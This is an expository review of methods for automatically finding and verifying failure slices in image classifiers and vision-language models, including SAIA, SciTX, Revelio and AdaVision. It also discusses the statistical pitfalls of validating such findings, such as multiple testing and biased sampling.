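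The scores depend on the auditing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% to 61% of the tests when one language model wrote the edits and acted as judge, and 53% to 54% when another did. Switching between two image editors changed the result by about one point. The judge agreed with each of the two people on roughly 87% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other. Judging errors and the remaining bad edits could explain some of the failures, but they are unlikely to explain failures on 40% or more of all tests. The finding that these models often overlook changes to evidence they have just cited is therefore much more secure than LANCE's drop of a few points.

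Other recent work checks what an edit changes as well as where. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested edited images of the retina, using separate classifiers to judge whether each image still appeared to show the same eye and a patient of the same sex. Even minor edits could destroy many of the features that identify an eye. Editor settings chosen only for realism and successful edits did not reliably preserve the patient's identity. For one editing method, people judged the original and edited images to show different eyes more often than the same eye. Weaker edits preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or edit success. LANCE's CLIP filters mainly test whether an edit succeeded and the image stayed broadly similar, so they could miss such changes.

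A classifier used to check edits can also make mistakes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals* warns that a meaningless pattern may fool both the target model and the checking model, and that six standard measures of edit quality would not detect this. It instead measures what a model learns from the edited images, since a model should learn nothing useful from a meaningless pattern.

For small test sets, people can relabel the edited images. Ding and colleagues also edited 48 driving scenes to change the number of axles on a vehicle, and labelled the edited images with the new number. Qwen3-VL-8B counted the axles correctly in 69.0% of the original images but only 34.5% of the edited ones. Because the labels describe the edited images, the label drift that affects LANCE cannot explain this drop.

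## Systems that revise their hypotheses after each experiment

Most of the searches described so far run once, testing each failure hypothesis without using the result to form a better one. In a closed loop, an auditing model uses the result of each experiment to choose the next. Suppose a target model gives high scores to most dog sleds in snow, but also to sleds on a beach as long as huskies pull them. A single pass that proposed only "snow" would end with a poor description, whereas a loop could find the beach images and then test "husky". AdaVision already worked this way with a person in the loop. Newer systems replace the person with a language model or a search algorithm.

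### SAIA's actions and its self-check

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a loop built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user supplies a target model and a class, such as "suit". SAIA then looks for a *reliance*, an attribute that changes the target model's score for the class while the object stays in the picture. The search needs no labels or known errors. But a reliance isn't necessarily a failure slice, since a detector that scores suits at 0.9 on men and 0.7 on women may still detect the suit in both cases.

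SAIA has six actions, which it combines by writing short Python scripts:

- **Query:** run the target model on an image and read its score.
- **Retrieve:** fetch the images from a fixed dataset that score highest for the class.
- **Generate:** produce a new image from a text prompt.
- **Edit:** change one attribute of an existing image, such as the colour of a suit.
- **Summarise:** describe in words what several images have in common.
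- **Log:** put images, scores and notes in a notebook that stays available throughout the run.

SAIA runs a self-check on each conclusion before returning it. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All twenty prompts include the object, but only the first ten include the attribute, and other details vary. A text-to-image model renders the prompts and the target model scores the results. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns its description. Otherwise, it receives the twenty images with their prompts and scores, plus the ten highest-scoring real photographs, and writes a new list of hypotheses to test.

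The loop runs for at most ten rounds. If no hypothesis has passed by then, SAIA returns the one whose predictions matched the target model best. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and a full ten-round run costs about $3.

Repeating the check gives a wrong hypothesis more chances to pass. Suppose at least 15 of the 20 images had to score as predicted. An attribute with no effect would pass a single round about 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one such pass in ten rounds is 19%. SAIA's rule compares averages instead of counting images, but it has the same weakness. Checking the final description once more on fresh images would remove most of the problem.

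### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings. The self-check then produced images of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, and some of the bears in educational settings scored lower than expected. According to SAIA's analysis, the highest scores went to bears that a child was directly interacting with. Classrooms without people scored only moderately, and changing the surroundings of a bear by itself made little difference. SAIA therefore replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" as the hypothesis for the next round.

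Li and colleagues' benchmark includes a teddy-bear detector that depends on a young person being present. If that was the detector in this run, the revised hypothesis is close to the truth, although "interaction" may be unnecessary.

The first hypothesis failed only because some of the generated classrooms were empty. If the generator had put a child in every classroom and nowhere else, the two groups would have separated cleanly and SAIA would have stopped at the wrong description. The self-check tests whether a description predicts scores, not whether it names the cause. It helps most when uncontrolled variation among the prompts happens to separate attributes that usually occur together.

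A run on a suit detector went similarly. SAIA first attributed the detector's scores to "corporate settings", but some corporate images scored low and others scored high. After another round, it settled on the wearer's gender. In the examples on Li and colleagues' conference poster, suits on men scored 0.65 to 0.75 and the images in the low group scored 0.17 to 0.27.

### A benchmark of 130 detectors

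To measure how often such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 target models with known reliances. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. The 18 kinds of reliance cover two genders, two age groups, five colours, two materials, six settings and the object's state, such as an open umbrella. Some models reverse a stereotype, for example by responding more strongly to aprons on men, and SAIA did worse on these.

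For an image $x$, let $O(x)$ be the object detector's score. The combined model returns

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a random value from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent}\\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present}\end{cases}$$

This formula comes from the poster. The paper describes $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is absent, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger reliance. These statements are incompatible, because multiplying a score of 0.8 by 0.9 only lowers it to 0.72. The poster's formula lowers the same score to 0.40 at $\alpha=0.5$ and to 0.08 at $\alpha=0.9$, so a higher $\alpha$ does mean a stronger reliance. An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the poster's formula, because accuracy falls as $\alpha$ rises, although the text there wrongly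 labels $\alpha=1$ as "no discount".

At $\alpha=0.9$, an image of a bird away from the beach scores about as low as an image with no bird. Few real models are likely to have such a sharp dependence, so $\alpha=0.5$ is probably the more realistic setting. SAIA's instructions also make the benchmark easier. They include a direction to consider context and demographics, and two worked examples, one of a classifier that scores white dogs higher and one of a classifier that scores surfboards higher on a beach. The planted reliances include both colour and beach settings.

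### What the extra rounds contribute

Li and colleagues measure a description's *predictiveness* by generating ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then calculating the share for which the target model's score falls on the expected side of a threshold. They plot the results by round but do not print the values. Average predictiveness rises over the rounds at both strengths of reliance and approaches that of the true descriptions. It is higher at $\alpha=0.9$ and levels off sooner there. The upward trend holds for gender, age, colour, state and setting, with some fluctuation in the early rounds when the reliance is weak.

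Some of this rise is built in, because predictiveness is nearly the same test that determines whether SAIA continues. Comparisons with three systems that don't revise their conclusions are more informative. The first was an agent with the same tools and language model but no self-check, modelled on an earlier system called MAIA. The second only described the highest-scoring images in a dataset. The third ran ten independent copies of the MAIA-style agent and kept the most predictive of their ten conclusions. SAIA beat all three, but its lead over the third matters most. That system also had many attempts and chose by predictiveness, so the feedback must have contributed something that repeated guessing did not.

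SAIA's advantage looks smaller when the descriptions are judged on accuracy. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the planted reliance and two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a rival, and asked which matched the reliance more closely. At $\alpha=0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA's lead was smaller at $\alpha=0.5$.

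Ten further models relied on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA named both attributes for four of them. The agent without a self-check did so for none of them. The other five responded fully to either attribute, and SAIA named both for only one. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. That fits one of the four unsuccessful runs, but in the other three SAIA found neither. For the bench detector, it returned "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". When either attribute is enough, removing one often leaves the score unchanged, so removing them one at a time can make both look irrelevant. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because a real model may have several separate weaknesses.

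The loop can also help a system cope with faulty tools. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. In 80% of these corrupted trials, SAIA detected the problem and either ignored the images or changed the experiment, for instance by editing a real photograph instead of generating one. An unrelated picture is much easier to spot than an edit that subtly changes a second attribute.

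### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crossings

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP's image encoder and the YOLOv8 object detector, which was trained for driving scenes. For CLIP, the score was an image's similarity to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8 gives higher scores to pedestrians at crosswalks and to cyclists seen from certain angles.

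The researchers then collected real photographs with and without each attribute:

| Target model and concept | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
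| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, but their sizes change. CLIP's three differences are smaller in real photographs, with the one for wine glasses close to zero, while YOLOv8's two are larger. Li and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these averages, so the smallest differences could be noise.

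The finding about teachers is also hard to call a failure, because the classroom is often the only thing in a photograph that marks a person as a teacher, and a good model would use it. The pedestrian result looks more like a failure, since people can be pedestrians without a crosswalk, and an average score of 0.07 suggests that YOLOv8 missed most of the people in the second group. But SAIA's full description mentions people seen from the side while walking as well as urban crossings, so the two groups of photographs may differ in pose, and perhaps in how large the people appear. Erasing the crosswalk from the same photographs would show how much of the difference it causes.

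### SciTX and the explanation of single errors

SAIA describes a tendency across a whole class. *NEMO*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, concerns a narrower task, which is to explain in free text why a classifier got one particular image wrong. The same work introduces SciTX, a method for this task with four stages:

1. **Observation:** retrieve observations that contrast with the error.
2. **Hypothesis:** have a multimodal language model propose several possible causes.
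3. **Experiment:** make one counterfactual intervention for each hypothesis.
4. **Conclusion:** choose the hypothesis whose intervention moves the prediction furthest towards the true class.

If $x$ is the misclassified image, $y$ its true class and $x_h$ the image after the intervention for hypothesis $h$, one way to write the last step is

$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\;\big[P(y\mid x_h)-P(y\mid x)\big]$$

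Suppose a classifier gives "dog sled" a probability of 0.20 for a sled pulled by schnauzers at dusk. Brightening the sky raises this to 0.35, and replacing the schnauzers with huskies raises it to 0.70. The shifts are 0.15 and 0.50, so SciTX would attribute the failure to the breed of dog.

This selection is stronger evidence than a caption's resemblance to the errors, because it measures an effect on the target model. But like Domino's naming rule, it always produces a winner, even if every shift is tiny. It also favours any edit that makes the true class more obvious. If an editor enlarged the sled while brightening the sky, "dusk" could win because of the larger sled, and a single intervention per hypothesis would not reveal this. SciTX chooses among the hypotheses it has already tested, whereas SAIA can go back and write new ones.

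SciTX outperformed methods that retrieve explanations from a fixed set of sentences, even when those methods were given a multimodal language model. AI practitioners also ranked it first in a study. But explaining one error doesn't establish a failure slice.

*NEMO* uses a language model to judge whether an explanation describes the factor behind the failure. Unlike the measures of Csurka and colleagues, this doesn't require a fixed set of sentences. The judge can accept "the dogs are an unusual breed" and "schnauzers instead of huskies" as the same answer. But fluent wording may influence it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested seven judges on a score called CRR, where higher is better. All seven scored lower when the answer they were judging came with a plain explanation. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 40.6% to 33.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 40.6% to 17.7%.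 The danger is probably smaller when the judge can compare an explanation with a known cause, as GPT-4 could in SAIA's benchmark, than when it has to work out the answer from the image.

### A questioner trained on wrong answers

Vision-language models can fail on any question about any image, which makes the search space much larger than a list of classes and attributes. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) search this space by training a second model to ask difficult questions. This questioner receives a photograph and writes questions about it, the target model answers them, and a larger verifier model checks both the questions and the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the questioner, but not the target model, to make high-reward questions more likely.

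The reward for a question is

$$R=\lambda_1(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{opening}})\,V(1-C)-\lambda_2(1-V)$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the target model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The questioner therefore receives a reward only if the question is valid and the target model answers it incorrectly, and receives a penalty of $\lambda_2$ if the question is invalid.

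The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The first is one minus the question's similarity to the closest question that the target model has already failed on the same image. The second is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ counts earlier questions in memory with the same first two words. For a question that begins with "How many", if the closest failed question has a similarity of 0.6 and nine earlier questions began the same way, the terms are 0.4 and 0.1. The second term would be 1 if no earlier question had the same first two words.

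Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO, with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, scored the results. ConMe, the best method without reinforcement learning, writes its second round of questions in response to the target model's first answers. Entropy measures how varied the openings of the questions are, with higher values meaning more variety.

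| Method | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of openings | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| ConMe | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Full reward | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Without the reward for openings | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Without either reward for variety | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

The last row shows why failure rate alone is a poor goal for an adaptive search. Without the variety terms, the questioner repeated a few kinds of question that caused failures, which raised the failure rate but narrowed the search. Comparing two audits by failure rate could therefore favor the one that revealed less about the target model.

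Human raters agreed with Gemini on 80% of judgments about whether a question was valid and 75% of judgments about whether an answer was wrong. The 25% disagreement about answers is large compared with ConMe's deficit of about eight points, especially if longer questions are harder to judge. One question from the trained questioner was about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Jain and colleagues present this question as a sign of progress, but their validity rules exclude questions that combine several parts. Some of the apparent failures may be due to confusing questions.

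The questioner also doesn't describe the failures it finds. Language models later label the questions with the broad skills they require, such as "damage detection". The skills that only the trained questioners covered had an average failure rate of about 50%, hardly above the 47.6% for all questions, so the labels show which topics the search reached more than where the target model is unusually weak. Comparing target models is more useful. The failure rate on detecting fine differences dropped from 58% for the 3B model to 12% for a newer 8B model, while the rate on reading signs fell only from 58% to 50%.

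### A search over combinations of named concepts

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, avoid the naming problem by choosing the words first. Their system, Revelio, searches for combinations of concepts, such as a distant barrier in fog, on which a vision-language model usually gives the wrong answer. It uses 30 concepts for driving and 33 for household safety. The driving concepts alone allow $2^{30}$, or about a billion, combinations, though many are physically impossible.

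A driving simulator renders the road scenes, and an image generator produces the indoor ones. In the road scenes, the target model chooses between making an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. In the indoor scenes, it answers questions such as whether broken glass puts a child at risk. Hand-written rules derive the correct answer from the concepts, so nobody has to label the images.

Revelio's first method is a beam search. It tests single concepts, keeps the five best candidates, adds one concept to each and repeats, up to combinations of five. It ranks a candidate $A$ by

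$$\text{value}(A)=\text{failure rate}(A)-\lambda\max_{B}\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $B$ runs over the candidates it has already chosen at that level. The fraction is the share of concepts that two combinations have in common. "Barrier, fog" and "barrier, rain" share one of three concepts, so the penalty is $\lambda/3$. This term has the same purpose as the variety terms in the questioner's reward.

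Beam search assumes that a combination that often causes failures will still do so when more elements are added, which is not always true. One obstruction caused failures 39.7% of the time, but adding a traffic cone cut this to 5.7%. The second method therefore uses half its tests for beam search and then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the failure rate of each untested combination and how uncertain that estimate is. It chooses later tests by sampling from these predictions, so it can try a combination because its predicted failure rate is high or because little is known about it.

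Each search could query the target model 1,000 times, enough for five images of each of 200 combinations. A combination counted as a failure if the target model got at least three of the five wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the road, random search found that 5% of its combinations met this standard, compared with 24% for beam search and 27% for the Gaussian process. Chaudhary and colleagues then retested the ten worst combinations from each search on 20 images each:

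| Target model | Setting | Random search | Beam search | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | Driving | 51.0% | 74.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Driving | 72.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Driving | 61.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | Indoors | 22.5% | 25.5% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Indoors | 12.5% | 2.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Indoors | 12.0% | 33.5% | 42.0% |

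The driving failures replicated very well, and many also occurred in other models. The ten worst combinations that the Gaussian process found for Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking caused failure rates of 76% to 88% in four other models. The indoor results were much weaker. Chance explains part of this, since a combination with a true failure rate of 40% will produce at least three errors in five images about 32% of the time.

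In the beam search on Claude Sonnet indoors, about 8% of the combinations met the three-in-five standard. A combination that fails 2% of the time would meet it less than once in 10,000 attempts, so something other than chance must have changed between the search and the retest. The question may have changed, because an indoor combination can match several safety rules and the system picks one of them.

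What counts as a failure also depends on the rules. One of Claude Sonnet's failures was making an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog, which is inefficient. Qwen3-VL did something far more dangerous when it drove on towards a dumpster in its lane because the light was green. Revelio can find only combinations of concepts that a person has listed. Chaudhary and colleagues say their main limitation is that people must define the concepts and rules by hand.

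### A catalogue that changes with the evidence

The active search in *VisionPsy-Nano* has no fixed list. A teacher, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B, looks for weaknesses in a student with 460 million parameters and keeps a written catalogue of them. Each round begins by choosing images from a set $S$ of data sources. The probability of drawing from source $s$ is

$$p_s\propto\frac{\epsilon}{|S|}+(1-\epsilon)\,\hat r_s$$

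where $\hat r_s$ is the student's failure rate so far on that source and $\epsilon$ is 0.35. With four sources and failure rates of 80%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the first would supply about 48% of the images and each of the others about 17%. The search thus concentrates on weak areas without abandoning the rest.

The teacher reads the current catalogue and writes questions aimed at the weaknesses it lists. The student answers, and the teacher grades the answers with access to the image. At the end of each round, the teacher groups recent failures and rewrites the catalogue, giving each group a severity. The researchers had started the catalogue with weaknesses from their own error analysis. Over successive rounds, the teacher rewrote all of these and added categories they had not listed, including needless refusals and gibberish arithmetic. Most of the new entries received the highest severity,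 but the teacher assigned those ratings itself.

Retraining provides a less circular test. The researchers trained some versions of the student on data aimed at its diagnosed failures and others on the same amount of random data. On reading documents, the best targeted version scored 72.5, compared with 70.3 for the best random version and 70.9 for the original student. In perception, reasoning and instruction following, the targeted version led the random one by 0.1 to 0.7 points and stayed within 0.2 points of the original. The diagnosis clearly helped in one of the four areas. The targeted data also drew on errors mined from existing labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the catalogue.

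## How often a described failure proves real

The statement "the model fails on dog sleds pulled by schnauzers" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Coherence: the images in the group share the description | People who look at the images agree that most of them fit |
| Failure slice: the target model does worse on all images that fit the description | Accuracy on new matching images, chosen without regard to the model's answers, is clearly lower than on comparable images |
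| Cause: the named attribute produces the errors | The errors change when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same |

Even a real failure slice can be attributed to the wrong cause. For example, a model might fail on schnauzer sleds because most of them appear in amateur snapshots with the sled half out of frame. A developer could still use the description to decide when not to trust the model, but adding schnauzers to the training data might not fix the failure.

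### A user study with 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people describe a real failure slice after looking at automatically discovered groups of images. They trained a classifier on COCO photographs, planted no failures in it, and kept 75% of the data for the search. Two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and a baseline that drew images at random from the classifier's errors each returned four groups for each of five classes (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), 60 groups in all.

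*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot. The method compresses the target model's features for each image into two numbers and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. It then clusters the images using these three numbers, few enough that the confidence has a real influence on the clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 10 errors in 20 images scores 5 and ranks ahead of one with 3 errors in 3 images, which scores 3.

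The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, and three participants saw each group. For each group, they looked at up to 20 images with the errors marked, wrote one description of where the model fails, and selected the images that matched it. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues ranked the images of the class by their CLIP similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and collected up to 40 that really matched, without knowing which method had produced the group or how the classifier had done on the images. They found at least 15 matches for 136 hypotheses and dropped the other 44. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the performance gap between the matching images and a sample of the class was more than 20 points.

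| Source of the group | Images fitting the description, out of 20 | Hypotheses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so at every threshold from 10 to 40 points. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the testable descriptions were wrong. The 35% rate for random errors is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how often a description would pass if its author had seen no errors. Individual verdicts are also noisy, since an accuracy of 65% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 12 points.

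A hypothesis's coherence, measured by how many of the 20 images fitted it, did not predict whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from PlaneSpot and Domino. The sample is too small to exclude a weak relationship, but the results rule out using coherence in place of a test on new images.

Participants also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they wrote three different descriptions. The matching was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. An automatic method that outputs one phrase per group does not show this ambiguity.

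The methods had ranked differently on benchmarks with planted failures. Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot recovered 88% of planted failures in synthetic images of simple shapes, while Domino recovered 64%. On COCO photographs, the figures were 48% and 38%. Domino's own evaluation also relied mainly on planted failures. A method's success at recovering planted failures is evidently a poor guide to how well people will interpret its output.

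The synthetic benchmark also gave very low false discovery rates, 2% for PlaneSpot and 7% for Domino. Calculating this rate requires a complete list of the model's real failures, which only a synthetic setting provides. But the models were 99% accurate outside the planted failures, so, as in the GESD benchmark, there were few other errors that a method could combine into a false group.

### How selection creates false failures

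Plumb and colleagues explain how a perfectly coherent group of images can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% produces a group with an obvious description and an accuracy of zero, although the model does well on zebras with people. Johnson and colleagues think this explains why they found coherence so uninformative, since the methods they tested tend to select images the model gets wrong.

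The number of descriptions a search tries creates a separate problem. Suppose a target model has a true error rate of 20% on every kind of image, so it has no failure slices. An audit tries 1,000 phrases and finds 30 matching images for each. The expected number of errors per phrase is 6, but some phrases will have more by chance. The probability of at least 12 errors, an apparent error rate of 40% or more, is

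$$\sum_{k=12}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{30-k}\approx 0.0095$$

Among 1,000 phrases, nine or ten will reach this level. Their apparent error rates will average about 42%, and they will top a ranking by error rate. A reader will probably find a plausible explanation for several of them.

An auditor can detect these false failures by testing each phrase on new images, which don't include the errors that put the phrase on the list. With 30 new images for each of the nine or ten phrases, the expected error rate falls back to 20%, and the chance that at least one phrase reaches 40% again is about 9%.

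The auditor could instead correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses (*Robust subgroup discovery*, 2021). Here, that lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.00005, so a phrase needs at least 17 errors in 30 images to pass. This removes nearly all false failures, but also most real ones. The table compares the options for a real failure slice with a true error rate of 40%. In the last row, the auditor collects 100 new images for each phrase that passes the first screen and corrects for about ten tests instead of 1,000.

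| Rule | False failures expected from 1,000 phrases | Chance of keeping a real slice with 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 errors in 30 images | 9.5 | 57% |
| 17 errors in 30 images (Bonferroni) | 0.01 | 5% |
| 12 errors in 30 images, then 32 in 100 fresh ones | 0.03 | 55% |

The two-stage rule removes almost all the false failures and keeps nearly as many real ones as the uncorrected screen. It needs about 1,000 extra images, compared with the 30,000 matches in the original search.

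Other fields have dealt with this problem for longer. In clinical trials, researchers sometimes single out a group of patients because a treatment seems unusually harmful or helpful to them. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls the resulting exaggeration of the effect the "winner's curse" and notes that ordinary confidence intervals are then too optimistic. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses by machine also use methods designed for testing many at once.

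*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, searches one part of the data and tests its findings on the other. It compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then applies a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those it reports. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. This suits an open-ended search because it doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance.

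Zhang and colleagues' trend test and Li and colleagues' self-check need a similar correction because both allow several chances to pass.

### Finding images that fit the description

A test on new images is reliable only if the sample is representative. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find matches for 180 descriptions because checking every image in a class for each one would have taken too long. But CLIP's highest-ranked images are not typical of a class. The classifier recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", compared with 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP favours clear, unobstructed views. For skis, accuracy was lower on CLIP's top 100 (62%) than on the whole class (74%).

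For this reason, in their main analysis they compared CLIP's matches for a description with its matches for the class name, hoping the bias would cancel out. As alternatives, they tried comparing the description's matches with the whole class, and ranking images by how much better they fitted the description than the class name alone. For the hypothesis "giraffes with zebras", this *contrastive* ranking stops an image from scoring highly just because it shows a very clear giraffe.

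| Ranking of matching images | Comparison | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to description | CLIP's top images for the class | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Similarity to description | Whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Contrastive | Whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The order of the three methods stays the same, but the share of correct hypotheses nearly doubles from the second row to the third. In the second row, the matching images are probably too easy for a fair comparison with the whole class, and in the third they are probably too hard. The true share may well lie between 37% and 68%, so Domino's 73% is not a fixed property of the method.

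In a small trial with five hypotheses, the choice of ranking method made a large difference. With contrastive ranking, 75% of the top 80 images really matched, compared with 48% for the other method. But even among the true matches, the classifier's accuracy was 30% on the contrastive sample and 47% on the other. That 17-point difference is almost as large as the 20-point gap that defined a correct hypothesis.

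An auditor can avoid this bias by drawing images of the class at random and labelling which ones match. The rarer the attribute, the more images the auditor has to label. If 5% of the class matches, the auditor must label about 600 images to find 30 matches.

Dropping hypotheses with fewer than 15 matches could also distort the results. If all 44 dropped hypotheses were wrong, the overall share of correct ones would be 39% instead of 51%, and if all were right, it would be 63%. The cutoff removed 15% of hypotheses about random errors but nearly 30% of those about PlaneSpot's and Domino's groups. These groups may have prompted more specific descriptions, which fewer images fit. Some dropped hypotheses could describe real failures under rare conditions, which a developer is least likely to notice unaided, while others could be based on a few unusual photographs. Contrastive ranking reduced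 the number of dropped hypotheses to 20, so many of the missing images were in the dataset but CLIP had ranked them too low.

### When people steer the search

AdaVision lets people check a hypothesis while they are still forming it, and change the description if the failures do not persist. Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with machine learning training to search for failures in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a version that only searched for the text they typed.

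Users found nearly twice as many failing images with the full tool. With it, 28 of the 40 users found at least one description that led to eight or ten failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 users without it. A tool that steers the search towards failures can collect ten of them from a group on which the model usually succeeds, so reaching that count does not by itself establish a failure slice.

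Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on new images. They took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, covering six ImageNet classes such as banana and broom. For each description, they retrieved photographs from the web and labelled the first 50 that matched, excluding any that AdaVision users had already seen. The AdaVision users had searched for failures in only one of the two target models, ViT-H/14.

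| Source of images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search for the class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, phrases from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, phrases from a captioner | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's descriptions found harder images than a web search for the class name did, with failure rates about six times as high for ViT-H/14. The increase was only six or seven percentage points, though, compared with 27 for AdaVision. Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's groups are close to the baseline, which is true of the ImageNet figures, but the web search is the fairer comparison because it uses the same source of images.

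The table also overstates Domino's success because it leaves out descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the class, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". These made up 62% of the phrases from templates and 33% of those from the captioner. Some of the sensible descriptions still did not identify real failures. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described a coherent group of images, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

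Domino did much better in the user study by Johnson and colleagues than in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, and the amount of data may be one reason. Gao and colleagues ran Domino on ImageNet's validation images one class at a time, so it had 50 images to divide among 25 candidate clusters, an average of two per cluster. They also used automatic descriptions, whereas people wrote the descriptions in the user study. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well clustering can work with more data and human-written descriptions.

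AdaVision had an advantage too, because its users had searched the same web collection that later supplied the test images. Two results suggest this does not explain its lead. ResNet-50 also failed often on images that matched the descriptions, although its errors had not guided the search. ViT-H/14 still failed on about 23% of the matching images when they came from Google Image Search instead.

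Retraining the model on 20 images for each AdaVision description raised its accuracy on other images matching those descriptions from 72.6% to 91.2%. Retraining it on the same number of ordinary web images of the six classes raised accuracy to 82.5%, so just over half the gain did not depend on the descriptions.

### Recent checks and evidence of cause

Some newer evaluations measure people's preferences rather than whether the descriptions are correct. Chen and colleagues had four practitioners compare HiBug2 with its predecessor on coherence, coverage, insight and user experience. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but none of the criteria required a test on new images. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) included such a test, but for image generators. It generated 50 new images to check each of 20 biases that experts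 had found, and reported some false positives.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks both whether a failure is real and what caused it. It makes small changes to an image and to the question about it, then looks for changes in a vision-language model's answer. Since an edit can change the correct answer, a second model judges whether the original answer still holds before it sees the target model's new one. The second model confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those it confirmed. These rates imply that both the second model and people would accept about three-quarters of the candidates as real failures.

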